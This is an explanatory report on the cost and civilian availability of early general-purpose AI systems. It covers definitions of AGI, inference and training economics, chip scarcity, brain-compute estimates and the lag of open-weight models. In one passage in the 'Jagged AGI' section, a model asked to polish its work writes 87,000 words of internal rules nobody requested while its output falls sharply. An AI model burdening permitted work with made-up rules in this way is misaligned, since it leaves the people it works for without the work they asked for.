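# What early general-purpose AI systems cost, and when civilians can use them

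## What early AGI and civilian readiness mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. For decades it was a research goal with no set date. By late 2026, developers were selling systems that some of their own executives call AGI, which raises the practical question of who can afford and use the first general-purpose systems. A company can have such a system for months before anyone outside uses it. Once on sale, the system can still cost too much or fail too often for a household or small firm to depend on it.

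Early AGI means the first systems that meet, or nearly meet, a stated definition of AGI, before years of falling costs. Civilian readiness means that ordinary people and firms can get a system, afford it, rely on it and lawfully use it. "Civilian" excludes developers' own staff, governments and armed forces, who may have a system earlier or on other terms. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces the term AGI to a 1997 definition from the field of international security, which described systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations".

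### Three definitions and one model

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This standard is demanding because the system must work largely by itself and outperform people, while many other definitions require only that it equal them. The definition also ties intelligence to the labour market. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and institutions, and asked why economic value should set the threshold at all.

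Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, prefer a scale to a single threshold. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) ranked general systems against adults who already have the relevant skill. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The rating requires only non-physical tasks. It depends on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, since law, ethics or custom can keep a capable system out of work. The researchers criticized OpenAI's wording partly because it seems to require deployment before any value appears. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. They thought Competent AGI was the closest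 match to many earlier ideas of AGI, and put OpenAI's threshold two levels higher, at Virtuoso.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, asks whether an AI is "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do with a computer. One person can apply this test at a desk. It excludes physical work and dealing with other people. Mollick concedes that it also excludes most actual jobs, because using a computer is only part of them. Taken literally, "as good as most human experts" means as good as the median expert, so the threshold is near DeepMind's Competent level, except that it compares the AI with experts instead of skilled adults.

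Mollick applied this test to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, and answered "almost". Mollick had the model turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, which there seem to be no public instructions for doing. It read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games, which worked at the first attempt. Mollick also told it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need twenty minutes of human attention a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects are coming, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of MBA students. Mollick stopped the experiment before customers could pay, so it is unknown whether the model could have run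 the business.

The model did not notice the problems in its own work, though each repair took only minutes once Mollick had pointed out the problem. He had it recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), an article on the same trial from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes a similar case. Fable 5.2, directing teams of other AI agents, built 328 three-dimensional worlds of uneven quality in two days. It was then told to stop building and polish the existing worlds. Within days, output had dropped from hundreds of new worlds a day to about a dozen, and the model had written 87,000 words of internal rules to govern the polishing.

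Mollick calls this mixture "Jagged AGI". He had already used the phrase for two much weaker models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted in April of that year. Those models were unreliable, and people often needed expertise to find out where they worked. By November 2026, simple errors and hallucinations (confident false statements) no longer explained the gaps, which were more in taste and judgement. The label means only that a system's abilities are uneven, so two systems that share it can differ widely in overall ability.

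Whether early AGI exists depends on the definition. Fable 5.2 nearly passes Mollick's test, which is enough to count as early AGI. The case is weaker under OpenAI's charter, since Mollick thinks that if AGI means an AI consistently running a business by itself, "we are likely not there yet". DeepMind's scale allows no firm answer, because Morris and colleagues supplied no benchmark and declined to fix the share of tasks that a system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from DeepMind, has since proposed testing a system on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and comparing it with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Those adults are probably easier to beat than the skilled adults in the 2023 scale. Several of the faculties, including learning and social cognition, still lack good tests.

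Other definitions widen the range further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts, including the "high-level machine intelligence" of expert surveys and a much stricter standard under which a system must match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. At the permissive end, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already general, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the whole internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query. By that criterion, an expensive early system would hardly count as AGI.

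Announcements by developers do little to settle the matter. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company thought Astra likely marked the start of what its charter describes. Yet when a reporter asked for a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The term had earlier been a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but no longer was. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age to expect trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. That would be a serious objection under the DeepMind scheme, where a system can be shown to fall short of a level by finding tasks that people can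 typically do and it cannot.

### From first experiment to daily use

What a system costs depends on where it is in its life, and the same model runs up quite different bills along the way.

Before a developer trains a large model, its researchers train many small ones. They vary the mix of text, the design of the network and the settings of the run, and keep what works. The computing used in these experiments is called research compute. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers.

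The final run begins with pretraining. The model receives a passage of text and predicts the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the correct word becomes slightly more probable. The developer repeats this over an enormous amount of text and other data. Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser's article that predicting well requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, and that this makes possible abilities that nobody trained for directly.

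In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of checks, and a grader scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model has to run many times to produce these attempts, so part of this stage resembles ordinary use, although it counts as training. Training compute is the total FLOP used across both stages to produce one finished model.

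Once the model is finished, every question or task uses inference compute, the computing that runs it. A short answer needs little, but an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, needs far more because each step runs the model again. 凤凰网 describes an extreme case in which an engineer at Anthropic gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to build a prototype operating system. The model used more than 1,000 sub-agents, working around the clock for eight days, and the resulting system starts up on a laptop.

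A simple formula shows why the two kinds of spending have different effects. Let *F* be what a developer spends on research and training, *v* the cost of inference for one task, and *N* the number of tasks that the model ever does. The average cost of a task is then

*F*/*N* + *v*.

Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop. If it does a billion tasks, its developer must recover $2 on each of them, but if it does 100 billion, the share falls to two cents. The inference cost *v* does not shrink in this way, since every task incurs it. A high *F* limits how many firms can build such a system, and a high *v* limits who can use it. A system can be expensive to develop and cheap to run, or the reverse, so its training cost alone is a poor guide to what a customer will pay.

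### Five conditions

A civilian can depend on a system only when it is capable, reliable, and affordable enough, enough chips are available, and its use is permitted.

Whether a system is capable enough depends on the job. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a marked weakness in even one faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can do. Reliability is harder to establish, because the same model can produce wildly different results when it repeats a task, particularly a complex one. A single success shows that the model can do the task, but not how often. Burnell and colleagues therefore consider trials on the actual workflow essential, whatever the benchmarks show. A model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, also does not show that its work is dependable. Performance depends on the user too. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as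 Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that produced its best results.

Whether an early AGI system is affordable depends on the buyer. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, found Mollick's demonstrations convincing but could not repeat them because he could not afford more than a few minutes of Fable at a time (Downes, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). A company that would otherwise pay a specialist for a week might consider the same bill a bargain.

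Civilian readiness requires enough chips to serve everyone, which one customer's experience cannot show. A system that serves a million people well may not have the capacity to serve a billion, or to serve the same million if they use it much more heavily. According to OpenAI's *AI for human agency*, the typical power user of ChatGPT consumes seven times as much computing as the typical user. If ordinary users began to use it as power users do, each would need about seven times as much computing as they do now, at today's efficiency.

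Permission comes partly from the law and partly from the developer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, points out that the American review before Astra's release was voluntary and that Europe had no pre-release check. The decision to release therefore rested largely with OpenAI. Hospitals and banks also have their own rules to satisfy. Since the conditions can fail separately, and for different people, civilian readiness is unlikely to arrive on one date.

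### Five stages

An invention also goes through stages before it reaches everyday use, and much confusion about whether AGI "is here" comes from failing to distinguish them.

| Stage | Who can use the system | What has happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | The researchers who built it | The system has done the task at least once, under conditions they chose |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff | It does real work inside the company |
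| Restricted release | Selected firms, agencies or testers | Outsiders can try it on their own problems |
| General release | Anyone who pays and accepts the terms | It has a public price and public rules |
| Routine use | Ordinary people and firms, as a matter of course | All five conditions hold for the work in question |

Sarma and colleagues use three coarser stages, in which a capability exists, is deployed in widely used products, and measurably affects society. They note that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The finer division helps because much of the wait for civilians falls between the first two stages.

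Anthropic at first held back Claude Mythos because of what it could do in the wrong hands, according to *The Fabled Fable 5* in AGI Friday, a commentator's newsletter. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, the same model with guardrails, which declined questions anywhere near cybersecurity, biology or medicine and offered a weaker model for them. Because of these guardrails, Mollick (2026), in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, tested it on everything except software security. The public therefore got a narrower system than the one Anthropic had built. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached customers faster. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it within about a week of the launch, although it was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk.

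How long the last step takes, from general release to routine use, is the most open question. Sarma and colleagues cite two precedents. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. These precedents measure different things, since a person can open an account in a minute but a firm takes much longer to reorganise its work around a new machine.

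Some people expect the first AGI systems to be expensive and rationed, because they need a lot of computing power and good chips are scarce. Others expect them to become cheap and widespread quickly, as developers find more efficient methods and competition pushes prices down. A third view is that price hardly matters, and that ordinary use will lag the technology by years while people, firms and laws adjust.

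## The view that the first systems will be expensive and rationed

One argument for this view is that developers can get better results by using more computing power on each task, so a new ability tends to appear first at a high price. The chips that do this computing are also scarce. A developer whose system can help with AI research may gain more by using it for that research than by selling access. If all this holds, the first users of early AGI will be its developers, governments and rich firms.

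### Paying for performance

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, set out the argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Until late 2024, developers had improved language models mainly by enlarging pretraining. Reports then emerged that models much larger than OpenAI's GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, possibly because good training text was running out. Shortly before those reports, OpenAI had announced o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Its scores on a hard mathematics test rose as it used more inference compute per question.

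Extra inference can partly replace extra pretraining. Ord gives a rule of thumb, counting both in tenfold increases:

effective increase = increase in pretraining + 0.7 × increase in inference.

A model that gets 10,000 times as much inference compute (four tenfold increases) gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 tenfold increases in pretraining, so it performs roughly like a model with 600 times as much pretraining. But pretraining adds to the developer's fixed cost, *F*, while inference adds to *v*, the cost of each task.

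On the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2025, Ord gave the example of a transformative system that would need 10,000 times the pretraining of GPT-4 and, if built that way, would cost $1 an hour to run. If developers reached the same level through inference alone, the system would cost about $10,000 an hour and might change very little at first. Ord expects such a price to fall in steps, perhaps halving every few months, with new groups of buyers joining at each step. Ord sees some good in this gradual spread, since researchers and governments could examine a system years before it was in wide use. Even at $1 million an hour, a six-hour demonstration to the United Nations General Assembly might be worth the money. Costs will eventually stop falling, but Ord does not know at what level.

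The argument is strongest if pretraining stalls. In the October revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) moved the supposed plateau from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and noted that the gains from extra inference often level off too. By February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he expected developers to return to pretraining and combine it with extra inference, partly because heavy inference limits how many people can afford a model. Improvements from better pretraining do not come with the 10,000-fold price.

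### What o3 cost

OpenAI's o3 is the usual example of an ability that was very expensive when it first appeared. In December 2024 the company let ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests, try an unreleased version on the first ARC-AGI test. The solver has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Most people find the puzzles easy, but OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had scored only 5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles when it sampled six answers to each, and 87.5% when it sampled 1,024, which took about 172 times as much compute.

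The cost was hard to state because o3 was not on sale. ARC Prize at first reported that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that it gave no figure for the more expensive setting. The foundation's early estimate for that setting was about $3,000 a puzzle. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported that the estimate had risen to about $30,000 by April 2025, after ARC Prize began using the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro. In December 2025 the foundation switched to the price of o3-pro, which was $80 per million tokens (words or pieces of words). o3 had produced about 57 million tokens per puzzle, so the estimate is now 57 × $80 = $4,560. The amount of computing was the same in all three estimates. By comparison, ARC Prize had paid people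 about $5 a puzzle.

The o3 that customers got in April 2025 was a different version. The Decoder reported that it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one, well below the laboratory demonstration. The gap had closed by December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at roughly 390 times lower cost, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. That is about $12 a puzzle, still more than twice what ARC Prize had paid people.

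Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from a research group that tracks AI, estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the $12 puzzle would cost between $1 and $2.50 in December 2026. Benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them and are more brittle elsewhere. The o3 run was also easy to make cheaper, since 99% of its computing had been spent on gaining the last 12 points.

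Meanwhile, a harder test, ARC-AGI-2, had become the expensive one. ARC Prize (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on it at $2.20 a task, while a system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 a task. New abilities tend to be expensive at first, but the price of each one falls fast.

### The price of reliability

Before ChatGPT existed, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, warned in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) that running costs might stop a capable system from becoming reliable enough to deploy. He pointed out that a model that is right 95% of the time looks excellent but may go wrong in a long exchange. Over 20 dependent steps, its chance of making no mistake is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% accuracy, it would be 82%. Barak expected the last few points of accuracy to take disproportionately more computing.

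Barak's estimate begins with a model of *X* trillion parameters. At 2022 prices, a dollar would buy at most about 10,000/*X* tokens. A person speaks roughly 10,000 tokens an hour, so imitating speech alone would cost about $*X* an hour. But a worker also has to think, and a dependable system might need 10 to 100 attempts at an answer plus a way to pick the best. Barak therefore raised the estimate to between $10*X* and $100*X* an hour. He guessed that a system able to replace many remote workers might need 10 to 100 trillion parameters. At 10 trillion it would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour, and at 100 trillion up to $10,000. He thought a system costing $1,000 an hour was unlikely to replace people at scale. Training costs grow with the square of the model's size, so he put training at $50 billion for the smaller model and $5 trillion for the larger.

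The o3 test supports part of this, as OpenAI did improve accuracy through repeated attempts, using ten times as many as the top of Barak's range. The dollar figures are more dated, since Barak calculated them for 2022 hardware and said that better hardware would lower them.

A more stubborn version of the worry appeared in 2026 in *Agent economics*, which builds on Ord's idea that an agent's chance of success has a half-life. Suppose an agent finishes half of all tasks of length *h*, a quarter of those of length 2*h*, and so on. A task of length *t* then takes 2^(*t*/*h*) attempts on average. If each attempt costs *c* per hour of task and a person costs *w* per hour, the agent is cheaper only while

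*t* < *h* × log₂(*w*/*c*).

A tenfold price cut adds only 3.3*h* to the longest task worth giving to the agent, whereas doubling *h* doubles it, so cheaper computing is a poor substitute for reliability. But the model probably underestimates agents on long tasks. Gus Hamilton found that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, and Ord accepted his analysis in his thread with Tremlett. METR has also found that the time horizons of frontier models double every few months, so *h* is far from fixed.

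### Too few chips

Systems that use a lot of inference compute make a chip shortage worse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. Ord points out that if each copy needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

Chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, as of November 2026, says demand still exceeds supply. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Capacity for running agents also rose 4.6-fold in a year, but that is less than the roughly sevenfold increase that would be needed if every ChatGPT user became a power user.

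So far the shortage has led to high prices, as Downes found with Fable, but it has not kept frontier models off the market. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argued in 2026 that broad access to frontier models would narrow, partly because of compute shortages. His prediction is more plausible for long agent tasks than for ordinary questions, which take far less computing.

### Keeping the best system for research

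A developer can use its chips to serve customers, which earns money now, or to run experiments, which may bring the next model sooner. If the next model is worth far more, a developer with enough money from investors has reason to use fewer chips for customers and to delay selling its best system.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, put numbers on this. The forecast accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Dean divided a leading company's computing as follows:

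| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Internal work | 25% | 30% | 63% |
| Customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Internal work means producing training data, running experiments and running AI systems that do research. The share for experiments grows most, from 4% of the total to 35%. The AI researchers take only 6%, because Dean expects research labour to become plentiful while computing for experiments runs short. He also expects the company to delay its releases in 2027, since the models would be so useful internally.

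Dean calls this division a best guess, and it depends on the scenario's very rapid progress. Even with a smaller share, customers would get more service, because the company's total computing grows 60-fold and the part that serves them rises from the equivalent of 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 2 million. The company would also need those customers, since Dean projects $140 billion of revenue in 2027 against $100 billion of computing costs.

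OpenAI similarly says that adoption of its products brings in revenue, which pays for the next round of computing. Ord doubts that more computing causes the growth in revenue, and suspects instead that revenue determines how much computing the company can afford. On either account, a developer that stopped selling would need investors to replace the lost revenue.

Competition adds to the pressure to release models quickly. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that after Google launched Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" on 1 December 2025 and told staff to delay plans for advertising and improve the models. GPT-5.2 came out that month, four weeks after GPT-5.1, though OpenAI executives deny that they rushed it. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra quickly, although it isn't possible to tell from launch dates how long staff had been using a model beforehand.

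A lead also loses its value quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Leicht thinks a developer may have only six months to recover its research spending before someone distils its model by training a cheaper one on its answers. This encourages developers to sell quickly, but also to choose customers carefully, because a rival needs access to a model to copy it. Leicht expects stricter identity checks and tighter default access. Developers therefore seem more likely to sell late, or to selected buyers, than to refuse to sell, except when they withhold a model on safety grounds.

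### Who would get access first

For a time, $20 a month bought the best AI system in the world. Ord compared this with Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke. OpenAI then began to charge ten times as much for the version that uses the most inference, and Ord concluded that the era of equal access was over. But more expensive tiers may not earn more. Ord told 80,000 Hours that if fewer than a tenth of customers accept a tenfold price, each tier earns less than the one below it, and the mass market is the better business.

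Epoch AI's rate of decline gives a rough idea of how long rationing by price could last. A system that starts at $10,000 an hour would reach $10 in three years if its price fell tenfold a year, or in a little over four years if it fell fivefold a year. Small businesses would have to wait that much longer than large firms and governments, and by then newer systems would probably be selling at the top price.

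Ord is more concerned about use that never reaches the market. A developer, or the government of its country, could apply a million times the usual inference to each of a few important problems. One such job might not stand out in the total computing of a company with many millions of users. Many current rules focus on deployed models, so outsiders might not learn what the company could do. Ord wants governments to press developers to disclose the abilities of their best internal models.

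## The view that they will soon be cheap and widely held

People who expect AGI to become cheap and widespread give one or both of two reasons. The first is that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence does not in principle need a building full of chips. The second is that within months of a frontier model going on sale, another company has usually published a model that nearly matches it and that anyone can download. If these people are right, the first systems will be expensive only because their designs are immature and their makers have a short head start.

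### The brain as a yardstick

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computing would be enough to do the tasks that a brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods, one of which counts signals. Brain cells send each other electrical pulses, or spikes, across junctions called synapses. Carlsmith put the number of synapses at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and the rate at which each carries a spike at 0.1 to 1 per second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate each spike that crosses a synapse. Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives a range from

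10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP per second

to

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

The top of this range is 10,000 times the bottom. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he worked for, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, does about 8.3 × 10¹³, so about a dozen would reach 10¹⁵.

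In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave a 75% probability that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level system at human speed. He gave an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or better. By "human-level" he meant able to do new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, a far higher standard than most definitions of AGI. His estimates apply three years after it becomes widely known how to build such a system, not to the first one built.

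Byrnes started from Carlsmith's count but chose lower numbers. He thought 10¹⁴ synapses was a much better guess than 10¹⁵, and that 1 FLOP per spike was enough because some of what a neuron does may amount to simple "and" and "or" operations. This gave him at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly what the card can do.

Byrnes considered even that figure very conservative, because a chip does not have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He guessed that working directly would reduce the computation needed by a factor of perhaps 100, and admitted that he offered no justification for the number. In 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. PCs of the 1990s running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to play its games,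 but a programmer who wanted a perfect copy struggled to run it on a 3,000-megahertz machine.

Evolution also had little chance to make brains good at science. Byrnes cites a 2018 remark by another AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, that a program can play chess much better than any person while using far less computation than an insect's brain. How hard people find chess turned out to be a poor guide to how much computation it takes, and the same may be true of engineering or research.

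A tenfold error would not much change the economic conclusion. Byrnes noted that in 2023 anyone could rent eight of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips for less than $10 an hour. Ord's example of a system built through inference alone cost a thousand times as much.

### Memory may be the tighter limit

A chip has to fetch a number from memory before it can do arithmetic on it. The RTX 4090 can fetch about 10¹² bytes a second, and it can do some 80 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A brain has no such delay, because each synapse both stores information and computes with it. If a computer had to fetch one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, it would need the memory bandwidth of 100 cards, even though one card could nearly keep up with the arithmetic.

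Jacob Cannell, who read a draft of Byrnes's post, made a similar objection. As Byrnes understood him, Cannell thought that compressing a brain's memories would greatly increase the computing needed to use them. Cannell himself estimated that training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics processors, because of the memory required rather than the arithmetic.

Byrnes replied that a brain holds much less information than its synapses suggest. He guessed that about a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of knowledge a language model has, such as vocabulary and facts, and that this would compress to 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold ten times as much, or roughly 10 gigabytes (GB). The card could read all of that 100 times a second, and people seem to use only a small part of their memory at any moment. He also doubted that compact storage requires extra arithmetic. By his figures, one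 pass through GPT-3 took a tenth of the computing that the brain's language areas use in a third of a second. That comparison relies on his assumption that one pass does about as much as one human thought.

In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. He raised his ceiling for the brain from 10 GB to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which would take up 3 GB or more. He also conceded that he had confused useful information with storage capacity. A system that is still learning may need a lot of spare capacity to track possibilities, most of which will prove false. He left his probabilities at 75% and 85%, saying he had already allowed for errors of this size.

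The first correction weakens the claim about a single card. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so 100 GB would not fit, and reading it all would take a tenth of a second even at the card's full speed. But 100 GB is an upper limit, and five such cards could hold it. A small firm could afford five cards, so the broader claim about modest hardware still holds.

### Why the first design may need far more

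The brain shows that an efficient design exists, but researchers may find a less efficient one first. Byrnes's main doubt about his own conclusion was that they might miss some principle that saves the brain an enormous amount of computation, and make up for it with more computing power.

Anyone may download a model like Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, but hardly anyone can run it at home. It has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 GB, the memory of nearly 60 RTX 4090 graphics cards.

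Byrnes also considered that a large, inefficient system might pass an easier test before a von Neumann-level one existed. In early 2023 the median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI to need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 3,600 RTX 4090s, five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes thought this was far too high for the system he had in mind. But the Metaculus definition was much less demanding than his, and he thought a scaled-up language model might meet it. AGI by an easier definition could therefore arrive on expensive hardware years before better designs made it cheap.

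He did not accept that the first AGI must run on one of the world's largest clusters. Most experiments run on smaller clusters, so a start-up or university group might find a much more efficient method. That remains possible, though the systems closest to AGI in 2026 came from large companies with a lot of computing power.

### How far followers are behind

Open-weight models support the case for rapid spread independently of any argument about the brain. Anyone can download and run their trained parameters, so customers can avoid the developer's prices. Any company with enough chips can sell access to such a model, and it has no research or training cost *F* to recover. Competition should therefore push the price towards *v*, the cost of running the model. The developer also cannot withdraw the model later, because other people already have copies.

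*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many tests. It takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the top score to 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

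The gap grows each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Earlier releases trailed by 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024) to 130 days (DeepSeek-R1 in 2025). Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag corresponded to a difference in ability about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a developer's own staff probably have a longer head start.

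The public gap is also longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that October's best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

Epoch AI's figure differs from Raschka's three months partly because Epoch AI made its comparison before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released. Epoch AI also counted Claude Mythos Preview, which Raschka's method would exclude because it was not publicly available. This made little difference, since GPT-5.5 passed GLM-5.3's score in the same month as Mythos Preview did.

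The gap depends more on which skill is tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, tried Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated computer networks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well as a closed model from June, five months before Kimi's weights came out. Kimi was only two months behind on Raschka's general index. AISI had seen closed models make some of their largest jumps in long cyberattacks in the spring of 2026. Open models need time to match a jump like that, and a general index averages it with skills in which they have nearly caught up. The gap has narrowed even in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

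The choice of tests can also change the result for a single model. On Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 had caught up with GPT-4o by July 2024, 71 days after GPT-4o's launch in May. But SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four benchmarks and gave Llama 86 points against GPT-4o's 95.5. By its reckoning, open-weight models did not catch up until December, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, which makes the lag seven months instead of two.

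### What fits on a home computer

Households need either a model small enough to run on their own machines or a company that will run a larger one for them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Epoch AI measured the gap using two sets of exam questions (GPQA and MMLU), a composite index, and a website where people vote for the better of two answers. It concluded that any new frontier ability would probably be widely available within a year.

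The finding dates from August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, has no newer estimate for consumer cards. Since then, frontier models have become agents that can work for hours or days. Exam questions and votes on single answers are weak evidence of whether a small model can do the same. A one-year lag for answering questions is well supported as of 2025, but applying it to an early AGI system that has to run a long project would be a guess.

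### Benchmarks and real work

Larger open-weight models may also be further behind than their scores suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so the private tests are probably a better measure of how models handle unfamiliar work.

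Epoch AI's test of models on its own work supports this. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their jobs, with the context a new employee would get and one attempt at each. No model reliably met their standards. But the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even with those. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate how many months behind the open-weight models are.

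Evidence from longer software tasks is more favourable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, which means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's general one.

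Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model some months behind the leading ones, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000.

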